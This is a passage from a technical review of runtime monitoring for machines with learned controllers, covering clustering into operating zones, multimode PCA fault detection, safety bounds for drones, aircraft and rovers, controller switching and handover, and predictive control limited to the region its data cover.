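$D(C_i)$ is the number of bits needed to describe cluster $C_i$ itself, normally by the mean and variance of a Gaussian. Each point $d$ needs additional bits for its position within the cluster and for a label that identifies the cluster. Since an exact position would take infinitely many bits, the user sets a position resolution $E$, and $P(d \mid C_i)$ is the probability, under the Gaussian, of a small interval of width $E$ around the point.

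The cutting stage, CHOP, works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the points, and sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first.
2. Place a plane perpendicular to the first eigenvector, and sort the points by their position along that eigenvector.
3. Slide the plane from one end to the other, so that the points pass from one side to the other one at a time. After each move, add up the description lengths of the two sides.
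4. If the smallest total is below the description length of the undivided points, cut there and run CHOP on each part.
5. Otherwise, try the next eigenvector. If no eigenvector gives a worthwhile cut, leave the points together.

The pseudocode gives no starting value for the smallest total in step 4, but the accompanying explanation implies that it is the length of the undivided collection.

The second stage, MERGE, checks every pair of clusters and joins the two if a single description of both is shorter than two separate descriptions, repeating until no pair qualifies. Straight cuts often split a natural group, and MERGE rejoins the pieces. In the report's main two-dimensional example, CHOP cut off a few fragments of only one or two points. After 16 iterations, the data had settled into five clusters.

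### When a cut pays

The two modes at −5 and +5 show how the criterion works. For a Gaussian, the average number of bits per position grows with the base-2 logarithm of the standard deviation. The pooled data have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.1, and each mode on its own has 1, so separating them saves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 26 \approx 2.35$$

bits per point. The label that identifies one of two equally common clusters costs 1 bit. The net saving is 1.35 bits per point, or 1,350 bits for 1,000 points, which easily pays for describing a second Gaussian. CHOP makes the cut.

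Cutting a single Gaussian cluster at its mean leaves each half with a variance of $1 - 2/\pi$, or 0.363, of the original. This saves 0.73 bits per point, but the label adds 1 bit per point, so CHOP leaves the cluster whole. Cutting elsewhere doesn't help, because no code is shorter on average than the one based on the true distribution. If CHOP didn't count the label's bits, it would cut every Gaussian cluster.

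Between these cases, a cut midway between two equal clusters becomes worthwhile when their centres are about three standard deviations apart. Rare modes can still get their own zone. If one of the modes in the example accounted for only 1% of the points, separating it would save about 0.50 bits per point, while the labels would add only 0.08 bits per point because most points would have the same label. This is useful for machines whose riskiest phases, such as landing, are short.

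### What the demonstration leaves unsettled

Robertson and Manghwani scattered artificial two-dimensional data points along two interlocking C shapes to show that the method can handle clusters that are not convex. No straight line separates the two shapes. CHOP broke them into fragments, and MERGE put each C back together. They say they experimented with K-means and K-medoids, but they report no benchmark of their method against those or any other clustering method.

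It isn't clear how the reassembled C passes the description-length test if each cluster has a single Gaussian. Splitting a thin half-circle into two quarter arcs saves between 1.2 and 2.5 bits per point, depending on whether the Gaussian includes correlation, and the label adds only 1 bit. MERGE should therefore keep the arcs separate. The report allows other distributions but does not say that this example used one.

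The unmerged arcs may be better for monitoring. A T² boundary around a whole C is an ellipse that also covers the space inside the C, where the other C's points lie. Merging can make the set of points in a zone non-convex, but a single PCA model fitted to that set still has a convex boundary. An engineer could keep the arcs separate for monitoring and give all the arcs of one C the same zone name.

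Robertson and Manghwani also claim that the algorithm needs no parameters. The user doesn't have to supply the number of clusters, which is an advantage, but still has to choose $E$. In the example with two modes, $E$ makes no difference as long as it is much smaller than the clusters, because it adds the same number of bits with or without the cut. But $E$ does matter for coarse sensors. Suppose a thermometer reports whole degrees, and the values from 1 to 10 occur equally often. With $E$ at 0.001 degrees, slicing off the top value saves about 1.5 bits per reading and adds less than 0.5, so CHOP keeps cutting until every degree is its own cluster. With $E$ at one degree, the first slice gains almost nothing.

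Because $E$ is the same for all dimensions, the engineer also has to decide how many degrees of tilt equal one volt, and this scaling changes the eigenvectors too. The engineer must also choose whether to use a Gaussian and how many points the program can store before it starts to combine close neighbours. These choices are less troublesome than guessing the number of clusters, but the engineer should still vary them and check whether the zones change.

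The claim that the method "doesn't over fit" rests on an argument, not on a test with held-out data. The argument is that the algorithm looks for places to cut instead of drawing a tight outline around the points. The penalty for each additional cluster discourages needless cuts only when the data are roughly Gaussian. A steadily swinging pendulum, for example, spends most of its time near the two ends of its swing. If the data contain only its angle, cutting them at the centre saves 1.20 bits per point and adds 1, so CHOP would divide one ordinary motion into two zones. The resulting zones are patches that Gaussians can describe in few bits, and they need not match what an engineer would call operating modes.

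Robertson and Manghwani suggest that clusters are easier to separate in many dimensions, where points are sparser. Sparseness also makes each Gaussian harder to estimate. The acetone plant of Vyas and Mercangöz has 42 signals, so each zone with a full covariance matrix requires 42 means and 903 variances and covariances. Their 3,040 samples seem plentiful for one zone, but dividing them among ten would leave an average of only 304 per zone.

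### One model for each known mode

Process engineers often know the modes already, because a production schedule, a valve setting or the number of running machines defines them. *Monitoring multimode processes* (Zhang, Zhou and Chen, 2020) divides earlier methods into two families. One transforms the data so that all modes look alike and then fits a single model. The other identifies the mode and uses a local model for it, which is closer to the idea of operating zones.

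In 2019, Liu and Liu applied the local approach to an air-conditioning system in Singapore. They set the number of operating conditions using prior knowledge of which units were running, the season, and whether people were at work in the building. This gave three conditions for their data: two chillers with five pumps during working hours, two chillers with four pumps during working hours, and one chiller with two pumps during rest time. They then fitted a separate PCA model to each condition.

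The models were tested on 1,032 samples in which an error of about 1°C had been added to a water temperature sensor. A single PCA model detected 7.36% of the faulty samples, while the separate models detected 98.16%. The SPE limits help explain the gap. The limit was 0.14 for the rest-time model, which handled nearly all the test samples, compared with 1.04 and 1.30 for the other two. Each model has its own scaling, so these limits are not strictly comparable, but a limit loose enough for busy conditions would probably let small errors go undetected during rest time.

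The separate models did less well when the sensor drifted gradually by up to 2.5°C. They flagged 69% of the samples, compared with 11% for the single model. Liu and Liu counted only 800 of the 1,032 samples as validly matched to the rest-time condition, and the model flagged 89% of those. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the step that chooses which model to use, which happens before a sample is compared with any limit.

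Each zone also needs its own calibration. A 1% conformal limit requires at least 99 held-out normal samples from every zone, including the rare ones.

### Deciding which zone the machine is in

The simplest way to assign a zone is to read it from the schedule or the controller's settings. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) assumes that the operating condition is known at every step and changes instantly. A drone could take its zone from the current phase of its flight plan.

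Otherwise, the monitor has to infer the zone from the readings, usually by finding the closest one. Plain distance from the centre is a poor measure when zones differ in size. The Mahalanobis distance, the square root of T² with every component kept, corrects for this. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) applies it to features from a neural network and rejects a sample as an unknown fault if it lies too far from the centre of its cluster. The method gives each type of fault several clusters because, on the Tennessee Eastman process, the same fault formed separate groups in different modes.

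The Mahalanobis distance is itself biased towards wide zones. Suppose a narrow zone is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a wide zone is centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 4. A reading of 2.2 is 2.2 standard deviations from the narrow zone's centre and 1.95 from the wide zone's, so the Mahalanobis rule assigns it to the wide zone. Description length adds a penalty for width, here $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the narrow zone gives the shorter description, at 3.5 bits against 4.7. If the zones are not equally common, the more common one also has a shorter label, which favours it further.

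Whatever distance rule it uses, a monitor can miss a fault if it chooses the zone from the same reading it is about to check, because the fault can move the reading into a more lenient zone. Suppose the machine should be in the narrow zone, and a fault pushes the reading to 2.8. This exceeds the narrow zone's 99% limit of 2.58 and should cause an alarm. But both the Mahalanobis rule and description length assign the reading to the wide zone, where it is well within the limit.

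Islam and Carden's separate models caught every unannounced switch because the monitor kept using the model for the expected mode. As future work, they propose a network that identifies the mode from the sensor data and selects the matching model. With such a network, an unannounced switch from one normal mode to another could pass without an alarm. It seems safer to track both the scheduled zone and the zone inferred from the data, and to treat a disagreement between them as a warning.

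A machine may also spend minutes between modes, in states that belong to neither zone. Liu and Liu removed such transitional data before fitting their models, and Zhang and colleagues left transitions for future work. A monitor built without transitional data will either raise false alarms during each change or need its alarms turned off until the change is over. A learned controller may be least reliable then, so it would be better to collect enough data on transitions to give them their own zone.

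### Adding zones later

A machine will eventually enter a mode that the original data did not include. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends detecting the change, suspending anomaly decisions, retraining on data from the new normal conditions, and then resuming. But someone has to establish that the new conditions are normal. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series* assumes, for its study, that a system with no fault just before a change of conditions has none just after. This is reasonable if an operator ordered the change, but if a fault caused it, the monitor would learn the faulty state as a new zone.

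Updating a single PCA model brings another difficulty. If an engineer refits the model to each new mode in turn, its components suit the latest mode and may no longer describe the earlier ones. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues limits it by adding a penalty to the usual PCA objective:

$$J(P) = \operatorname{tr}(X_2^\top X_2) - \operatorname{tr}(P^\top X_2^\top X_2 P) + \operatorname{tr}\big[(P-P_1)^\top \Omega\,(P-P_1)\big].$$

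$X_2$ holds the standardised data from the new mode, $P_1$ the old components and $P$ the new ones, which must remain perpendicular and of unit length. The first two terms together measure how much variation in the new data the components fail to capture. The last term is a penalty that grows as the components move away from the old ones, and the matrix $\Omega$ increases it where the components mattered most to earlier modes. Without the penalty, the method is ordinary PCA, while a very large penalty keeps the old components whatever the new data.

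In a simulation with eight variables, Zhang and colleagues trained on one mode, then a second, and then returned to the first. Over 1,000 repetitions, the penalised model gave false alarms on 2.47% of normal samples from the returning mode, compared with 44.39% for ordinary PCA fitted only to the second mode. A mixture of PCA models trained on both modes had a slightly lower false alarm rate of 1.83%, but it detected 97% of the faulty samples, while the penalised model detected 100%. The penalised model clearly outperformed the mixture only in a similar mode that neither had seen, where its false alarm rate was again 2.47% and the mixture's was 51%.

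Zhang and colleagues also tested it on a coal mill at a power plant in Zhejiang, China, where the type of coal and the load determine the mode. In a third mode, without further training, the penalised model raised no false alarms in two fault cases and detected 98% and 89% of the faulty samples. Ordinary PCA raised false alarms on 91% and 23% of the normal samples. Although the penalised model wasn't retrained, the method does use data from each new mode. It first collects a few samples, assumes they are normal, and uses them to reset the averages and standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method works poorly when a new mode differs greatly from the old ones.

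A later version, *Self-learning sparse PCA for multimode process monitoring* (2021), gives many sensors a weight of zero, which makes each component easier to interpret. It estimates which weights matter by tracking how much each one reduced the error during training. The method requires the times of mode switches to be known.

More recent evidence suggests that this kind of penalty does not always work. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) trained a neural network rather than a PCA model on three parts of a plant in succession. By the end, its F1 score on the first part, a boiler, had fallen from 1.00 to 0.82. The average loss on earlier parts was 0.139 without protection and 0.135 with the type of penalty Zhang and colleagues used. The paper concludes that penalties alone are not enough for safety-critical monitoring.

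With separate zones, an engineer can mostly avoid the problem by keeping the old models unchanged and adding a new one. Storage is rarely an obstacle. A PCA model of 42 signals with 23 components has 42 averages, 42 standard deviations, 966 weights and 23 eigenvalues. Including its two control limits, a complete zone requires storing 1,075 numbers.

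## How does a zone get its safety bound, and what happens when the system leaves it?

The control limits stored with each zone show only how far normal readings spread, because recordings of normal operation include few accidents or none. Suppose an aircraft usually taxis within 2 metres of the centreline, and PCA puts the limit at about 5 metres on both a runway 45 metres wide and a taxiway 15 metres wide. A drift of 8 metres is unusual but harmless on the runway, while on the taxiway it puts the nose wheel on the grass.

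A safety bound therefore needs other information. Engineers can simulate accidents and mark the states that led to them, train a statistical model to find the boundary between good and bad outcomes, or set limits from what they know about the machine, such as its stopping distance. They also have to decide what the monitor does when the system reaches the bound, because a poorly handled switch between controllers can itself disturb the machine's operation.

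### Marking dangerous states by simulated crashes

Robertson and Manghwani used the simulation approach in the quadcopter project for which they developed their clustering method. They wanted to protect a drone from events such as a gust beside a building, which can flip it into a position its autopilot never recovers from, even at a great height. A skilled pilot flying manually can often recover it. The autopilot was ArduPilot, a conventional open-source program, not a neural network.

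Each simulated flight started on the ground, because the autopilot could not take over a drone that appeared in mid-air with its rotors off. Once the drone had climbed to a preset height, the software suddenly forced its roll and pitch to chosen values between −40 and 40 (presumably degrees). Robertson and Manghwani labelled that state by whether the autopilot recovered or crashed. They repeated this at five wind settings, from still air to 4 metres per second. Wind made little difference, which they attribute to the drone moving along with the air.

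A flying drone has only its sensor readings, so the map of safe and unsafe tilts could not yet serve as a monitor. The drone's motion sensor measures acceleration along three axes and rotation rate about three axes. Robertson and Manghwani trained a small neural network to predict from these six readings whether the drone would crash under its current controller. They used 10,000 samples from each wind setting, out of about 1.05 million in total. On the samples kept for evaluation, the network was right 91.4% to 93.2% of the time, depending on the wind.

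These scores are hard to interpret, partly because Robertson and Manghwani don't report missed crashes separately from false alarms. In the still-air data, 57% of the samples came from flights that crashed, so a monitor that always predicted a crash would score 57%. The network did much better, with errors on 6.8% of samples. If all of these errors were missed crashes, it missed 12% of the crash samples. If all were false alarms, it would have taken control away from the autopilot in 16% of the samples that the autopilot could handle.

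The monitor could perform quite differently in ordinary flight. Each forced tilt produced several sensor readings, and Robertson and Manghwani split the readings at random, so both the training and the evaluation data probably included readings from the same fall. The test states were also deliberately extreme. If one reading in 10,000 came before a crash in real flight, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real emergency. The six inputs also leave out height, and a tilt that the autopilot survived from the preset height could still be fatal 5 metres above the ground.

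Robertson and Manghwani do not test whether their PCA-based clusters work alone as a monitor. An engineer could still estimate a crash rate for each cluster by drawing random states from it and simulating what follows. After 299 runs without a crash, the engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of states drawn this way lead to one, because $0.99^{299}$ is about 0.05.

PCA could also help choose which states to simulate. Trying ten values of each of a plant's 42 signals would take $10^{42}$ runs, but trying ten values along each of the first two components would take only 100. But those runs would leave out faults like the jammed propeller, because the signals would keep their usual relations in all of them.

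### Recovering the drone

When the monitor predicts a crash, a component that Robertson and Manghwani call the "big switch" ignores the autopilot's commands and connects a second controller. The autopilot that normally flies the drone is a conventional program and the fallback is a learned one, which reverses the usual Simplex arrangement.

The fallback learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions many times and coming to prefer those that led to good outcomes. Training began in an unsafe state right next to a safe one. An attempt succeeded if the drone reached a safe state, and failed if it crashed or took too many steps. The first success came only after several days. Training then moved to a neighbouring state, where learning went faster because the solution was similar. The whole process took weeks and produced manoeuvres that Robertson and Manghwani describe as "crazy looking".

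Some recoveries use reverse thrust. A drone that is nearly upside down can reach stable inverted flight sooner than it can turn upright, and it loses less height. Near the ground, the planned response is therefore to stabilise upside down, climb, and then turn upright. The switch must not return control to the autopilot while the drone is inverted, because the autopilot can only fly upright and would soon crash it.

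Robertson and Manghwani suggest dividing the states into three coloured zones. In green states the autopilot is sufficient, in orange states only the learned controller can recover the drone, and in red states neither can. They didn't implement the red zone because they found no unrecoverable states when the drone had enough height. But red states must exist close to the ground, and a monitor that detects them might at least limit the damage. They showed recoveries from several positions, including a complete inversion, but reported no success rate.

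The project also did not show that the learned controller would work on a real drone. Robertson and Manghwani planned to train it first in a crude, fast simulator and then refine it in the detailed one. The controller would then adapt to small differences in the hardware, for instance by raising the rotor speeds if a hovering drone was slowly sinking. They ran out of time before they could claim success even in moving the controller from one simulator to the other.

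### Tracing the boundary with a statistical model

Simulating a full grid of states becomes impractical when each run is slow. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, NASA, 2024) examines software that taxis an uncrewed aircraft down a runway. One simulated run took about 3 minutes, so trying every combination of 20 values for each of four conditions would take 160,000 runs, or about 11 months.

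The aircraft's neural network takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates the distance from the centreline and the heading error. A simple conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. NASA's analysis tool, SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), treats the whole system as a black box and learns to predict how each run will end.

He, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* how SYSAI finds the boundary between safe and unsafe runs with few simulations. SYSAI starts with a rough model made of many regression trees, each of which divides the range of conditions into pieces and fits a simple formula in each piece. The prediction is uncertain where the trees disagree. SYSAI then simulates new conditions, concentrating on those near the predicted boundary, and updates the trees with the results. Finally, it describes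 the boundary with a simple shape such as a rectangle or an ellipse.

In one experiment, SYSAI varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and predicted its greatest distance from the centreline during the run. The runtime monitor uses an ellipse to approximate the set of starts from which the aircraft stays within 40 feet of the centreline. This ellipse encloses the safe starts even if they are rare, unlike a T² ellipse.

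SYSAI can find this boundary only after someone has decided what counts as a failure, and that decision strongly affects the results. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) reports that almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. The limit should come from the width of the runway, so it would be wrong to choose 50 feet just because the system then passes. For TaxiNet, a Boeing taxiing network tested in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, about an eighth of the 40-foot limit. It isn't clear whether NASA's runs used the same system.

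The analysis also found conditions that made the network unreliable. Its training images all came from 9 a.m. Earlier in the day the images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway and the success rate dropped sharply. A small black square added to the image to simulate dirt on the lens usually did no harm, but it caused large errors when it covered certain areas near the horizon or the front wheel. The network did not cause every failure. In one run, the engine ran out of fuel and the aircraft never moved.

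He and Schumann turn these findings into 28 requirements for a monitor called R2U2, which checks logical conditions on signals over time. For example, the starting point must lie inside the learned safe region, the network's outputs must not freeze or jump about, and the aircraft must not keep heading right for long when it is already near the right-hand edge. The monitor also compares the position of any dirt with SYSAI's map of sensitive areas, so that a harmless speck doesn't shut the system down.

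The monitor can also choose between two neural networks. One performs better overall, while the other is less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to the second when a spot appears in an area that is critical for the first. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional fallback takes over. This is an attractive use of zones because the system can leave one network's zone and still keep some of the performance of a learned component.

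Engineers still have to check each rule against the analysis. One of the 28 requirements allows taxiing from 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., but He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m., and the two earlier papers put the drop at about 1 p.m. The learned boundaries apply to simulated images from the same simulator that produced the networks' training images. None of the three NASA papers reports how many runway departures the monitor prevented.

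### Limits set by engineers

On the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the bounds come from distance measurements and braking tests. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles ahead and 45 degrees to either side, ten times a second. The safety software caps the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost of three nested zones and at 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again.

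Stopping distance explains why the speed limits tighten in steps. If the software needs a time $\tau$ to react and the wheels can slow the rover at a rate $a$, a rover moving at speed $v$ needs a clear distance of at least

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The table assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, values chosen for illustration.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
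| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m/s | 0.30 m | 2.25 m | 2.55 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.56 m | 0.71 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 0.35 m |

Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so the outer zones allow a small stopping zone. The rover's wheels slid on the smooth corridor floor, so Nesti and colleagues couldn't rely on such a formula and set the speed limits by experiment.

To test the zones, the researchers drove the rover at a wall or obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. The successive limits slowed the rover, and it stopped without a collision. They then threw a cardboard box in front of it during a normal run, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner period. In ordinary driving the outer zones had no effect, because the network never outputs a speed command above 1 metre per second.

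A simulated cyberattack then doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still finished the course, and the zones slowed it in the bends. On the straight section it began to weave and came too close to the walls, which triggered the outer zone and briefly the middle one. Nesti and colleagues think this happened because the network had never driven so fast in training. The distance limits kept the rover safe without measuring how unfamiliar its state was.

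The tests support the frontal limits better than the side ones. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller because cautious ones would have caused constant unnecessary stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They consider the smaller zones adequate at the network's normal speed. They show one run of each test and do not report a collision rate over many runs.

Engineers can also write such limits in a formal language, and software then turns them into a monitor. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) did this for uncrewed aircraft and tested the monitors in real flights.

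A PCA zone could use the rover's graded response, with a warning at the 95% limit, a lower speed at the 99% limit and a stop further out. The percentages would only determine how often each response occurs in normal operation, so braking tests would still be needed to set the permitted speeds.

### When to switch

Like the acetone plant's monitor, the NASA taxiing system's monitor waits before it reacts. He, Schumann and Yu tolerate implausible network outputs that last less than 2 seconds. Another of their rules raises an alarm only when a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts for over 10 seconds. At their speed limit of 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds. That is more than two-thirds of the 40-foot limit, so an aircraft that was already well off the centreline would cross the limit before the alarm.

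The switching boundary therefore has to lie inside the true danger line by at least the distance the machine can cover while the monitor waits. If the rover's monitor required three readings in a row instead of one, the extra 0.2 seconds would add 0.6 metres to the stopping distance at top speed. Slow chemical plants can usually tolerate such delays better than a tumbling drone.

Prediction can recover some of the lost time. *Learning When to Act* (2026) estimates a critical quantity $q$, such as the tilt of a pole, one step ahead:

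$$\hat q = q + \tau \dot q + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 \ddot q .$$

A pole that leans 8 degrees and is falling at 100 degrees per second will lean about 10 degrees after 20 milliseconds. If the predicted value exceeds the threshold, the backup takes over before the pole reaches it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their pendulum monitor needs such a prediction to guarantee stability, since a bad command could push the pole out of the recoverable region in one step. They left the prediction out because of the computing time, their cautious estimate of the region, and the fact that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

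The fallback also needs enough power left to act. The backup in *Learning When to Act* pushes in proportion to the tilt, up to the motor's maximum force $u_{\max}$. With a gain of $K_\theta$, it reaches that maximum at a tilt of

$$\theta_{\mathrm{sat}} = \frac{u_{\max}}{|K_\theta|}.$$

The motor reaches its maximum voltage at a certain angle and can't push any harder if the pole leans further, so the takeover threshold has to be below that angle. If the maximum is 10 volts and the gain is 1 volt per degree, the backup has to take over before 10 degrees.

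Software can also learn the switching rule. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used a detailed flight simulator, a learned rule consistently outperformed one designed by engineers. The recovery controllers in that study never gave control back, so the rule only had to decide when to switch to them, not when to switch back.

### When to switch back

The pendulum's separate thresholds for leaving and returning prevent rapid switching near the boundary (chattering). *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also uses two thresholds. It returns control to the main controller only when a measure of instability has fallen to a fraction $\alpha$ of its value at the boundary, with $\alpha = 0.1$ on the pendulum. Because the measure is quadratic, the inner ellipsoid, where control returns, is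 about 32% as long as the outer one in every direction. With four state variables, it has 1% of the volume.

The same fraction would not work as a return threshold for a PCA monitor with many components. In the acetone plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, a tenth of the theoretical T² limit is 4.2. With 23 components, T² averages about 23 in normal operation and would almost never fall that low, so the main controller would stay disabled even after the plant returned to normal. A percentile of T² in normal data, such as the median, would be a better threshold.

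Some designs also require a minimum time under the fallback, called the dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* warns that switching too quickly between two controllers can destabilise a machine even if each controller is stable on its own. A standard result in control theory shows how long is long enough. Suppose an error measure shrinks at a rate $\lambda$ under either controller, but each switch can multiply it by up to $\mu$, because the two controllers need different measures. The error still dies out if the average time between switches is longer than

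$$\frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}.$$

With $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 2$ per second, that is about 0.7 seconds.

He and Schumann limit how often their aircraft may switch between the same two components. The rover's emergency stop is stricter because it stays on until a person releases it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) calls such interventions latched. Latched interventions rule out chattering, but someone has to be available to restart the machine.

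### Handing over control

Many conventional controllers add up past errors and push harder the longer an error lasts. While such a controller is disconnected, its commands have no effect, so the sum can keep growing, and the controller may issue a violent command when it regains control. Robertson and Manghwani faced this kind of problem with their autopilot. They treated it as a black box, so they had no way to signal to it that its commands were being ignored. They suggest that some machines may need a gradual return of control, but they leave out the details.

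If engineers can modify the idle controller, they can feed it the command that the machine actually received, so that its running sum stays consistent with that command. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) uses this method in simulations and reports smooth transitions. A good version of it usually makes limits on the switching frequency unnecessary. If engineers can't modify the controller, the main alternative is a gradual handover. He and Schumann's switch can phase one component out over a short period, though they leave the problem of harmful jolts during switching to future work. Blending two controllers' commands is also risky, because if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average leads straight into it.

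The monitor can avoid a full handover by correcting the main controller's command. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes this as the common alternative to switching. The software looks for the safe command closest to the one the controller wanted:

$$u_{\mathrm{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\mathrm{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that the machine stays safe.}$$

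The rover's speed cap is a simple case. If the network commands 2 metres per second in the outer zone, the closest permitted speed is 1.5. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* notes that such corrections are smoother than switching. But the software needs information about how each possible command would change the machine's state, which a PCA model fitted only to sensor readings doesn't contain.

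## Can a controller be kept inside the region its training data cover?

A controller that predicts the effects of its commands can apply a zone's limit before it acts, by rejecting any command predicted to take the machine outside the zone. A monitor usually reacts only once the machine has reached the edge. The rover's speed caps protected it from walls, whereas a limit inside a planning controller mainly keeps the predictions accurate, since they are reliable only near the training data.

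### How optimisation exploits a model's errors

Suppose a controller compares 100 commands that would all work equally well. Its model has data on 50 of them and predicts their value with a typical error of 0.1. The other 50 lead to unfamiliar states, where the typical error is 1. If the errors are random, the highest prediction among the familiar commands will be about 0.2 too high, and the highest among the unfamiliar ones about 2.2 too high. The controller picks the highest prediction overall, so it nearly always picks an unfamiliar command and gets a worse result than predicted. A more thorough search increases the overestimate, to about 3.2 with 1,000 unfamiliar commands.

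*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) calls this model exploitation. It is a particular problem for controllers that optimise, because a controller that only copied past behaviour would be less likely to leave the region the data cover.

### Predictive control with limits on extrapolation

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of commands, applies the first one, measures the plant again and makes a new plan. Laurí, Sanchis and colleagues (2013), in *Latent Variable based Model Predictive Control*, add limits of the T² and SPE kind to the planning. Latent variables are combined quantities like the scores in PCA. The researchers find them with partial least squares (PLS), a relative of PCA that favours combinations useful for predicting the plant's outputs over those that merely vary most. The method works as follows:

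1. Record the plant in operation. Each row of data contains recent commands and measurements, followed by the commands given over the next several minutes. A second table holds the outputs that followed.
2. Use PLS to condense each row into a smaller number of scores, and fit a linear formula that predicts the outputs from them.
3. While the plant runs, search for the plan with the best predicted result, within the limits of the valves.
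4. Reject plans whose rows would be unlike the recorded ones.
5. Apply the first command and start again from step 3 with new measurements.

Steps 3 and 4 together solve

$$\min_{\text{plan}}\ \lVert r-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta u\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{T^2}{T^2_{95}}\le 1,\qquad \frac{\mathrm{SPE}}{\mathrm{SPE}_{95}}\le 1,$$

where $r$ holds the target outputs, $\hat y$ the predicted ones and $\Delta u$ the changes in the commands. The weight $\lambda$ discourages abrupt changes. The two denominators are the values that 95% of the recorded rows stay below.

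The validity limits are curved surfaces, and fast standard solvers accept only flat ones. The program therefore first solves the problem without the validity limits. If the plan breaks a limit, the program adds a plane that touches the curved surface and solves again. It repeats this until the plan satisfies both limits. It can stop early if time runs out, but the plan may then be outside the limits.

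A harder problem is that each row includes recent measurements, which no plan can change. In the drone motor example, with a T² limit of 6.63 and an SPE limit of 0.66, suppose the controller sets the current after measuring the rotor speed. If the speed is 1 standard deviation above average, the controller may choose any current from 0.15 standard deviations below average to 2.15 above. If a gust has pushed the speed to 4 standard deviations above average, the SPE limit requires a current at least 2.85 above average, but the T² limit allows at most 1.02. No current satisfies both limits, so the controller has no permitted command during the gust, when the drone most needs one.

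Laurí and colleagues avoid this by setting the past entries to zero when they calculate the two indicators, and recalculating the limits to match. The indicators then depend only on the planned commands. This removes much of the difficulty, but the controller no longer checks whether the plant's state resembles the training data. It would accept an ordinary sequence of fuel commands even if the water in a boiler were at a level it had never reached before.

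They tested both versions on a simulated boiler with two commands, fuel flow and water flow, and two outputs, steam pressure and water level. The controller took measurements every 5 seconds and predicted 10 minutes ahead. Each row had 254 entries, which PLS reduced to 100 latent variables. For comparison, they ran the PLS controller without validity limits and a conventional predictive controller with a model fitted by least squares.

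All four controllers performed about equally well in conditions similar to those in the recordings. The researchers then made large changes to the pressure target, the level target and the load on the boiler.

| Controller | Result after the large changes |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional | Reached the targets, but changes in one output disturbed the other most strongly |
| PLS, no validity limits | Much the same as the conventional controller |
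| PLS, limits on past and planned entries | Much less disturbance after the pressure change, but a lasting error after the level change |
| PLS, limits on planned commands only | Slightly more disturbance than with the full limits, but no lasting error |

The error persisted because the new level target was far outside the recorded region, so the controller could not reach it while staying within its limits. Laurí and colleagues plot these results but give no error totals, so it is hard to tell how much the limits improved control overall.

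Laurí Pla (2012) also tested limits on planned commands in his doctoral thesis, *MPC*, using a simulated twin-rotor machine with disturbed outputs. The limited controller outperformed the conventional one, but the two also used different models, so the limits may not explain all of the improvement.

### Putting a price on unfamiliar behaviour

A controller can be designed to penalise unfamiliar behaviour rather than forbid it. Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2024) take this approach in *Data-conforming data-driven control* because a new controller changes which states the machine spends time in, and a model fitted under the old controller may be wrong in those states. They compare their argument to Charles Rohrs's warning in the 1980s that self-adjusting controllers could generate rapid signals and set off vibrations missing from their models.

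Their example is a simulated system with two variables and one command $u$:

$$x_1^{\text{next}}=0.98x_1+0.1x_2+\tfrac{1}{9}x_2^2+w_1,\qquad x_2^{\text{next}}=0.95x_2+0.1u+w_2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are random noise. The original controller, $u=-0.2x_1-9x_2$, holds $x_2$ near zero, where the squared term is tiny. A linear model therefore fits the 500 recorded samples well.

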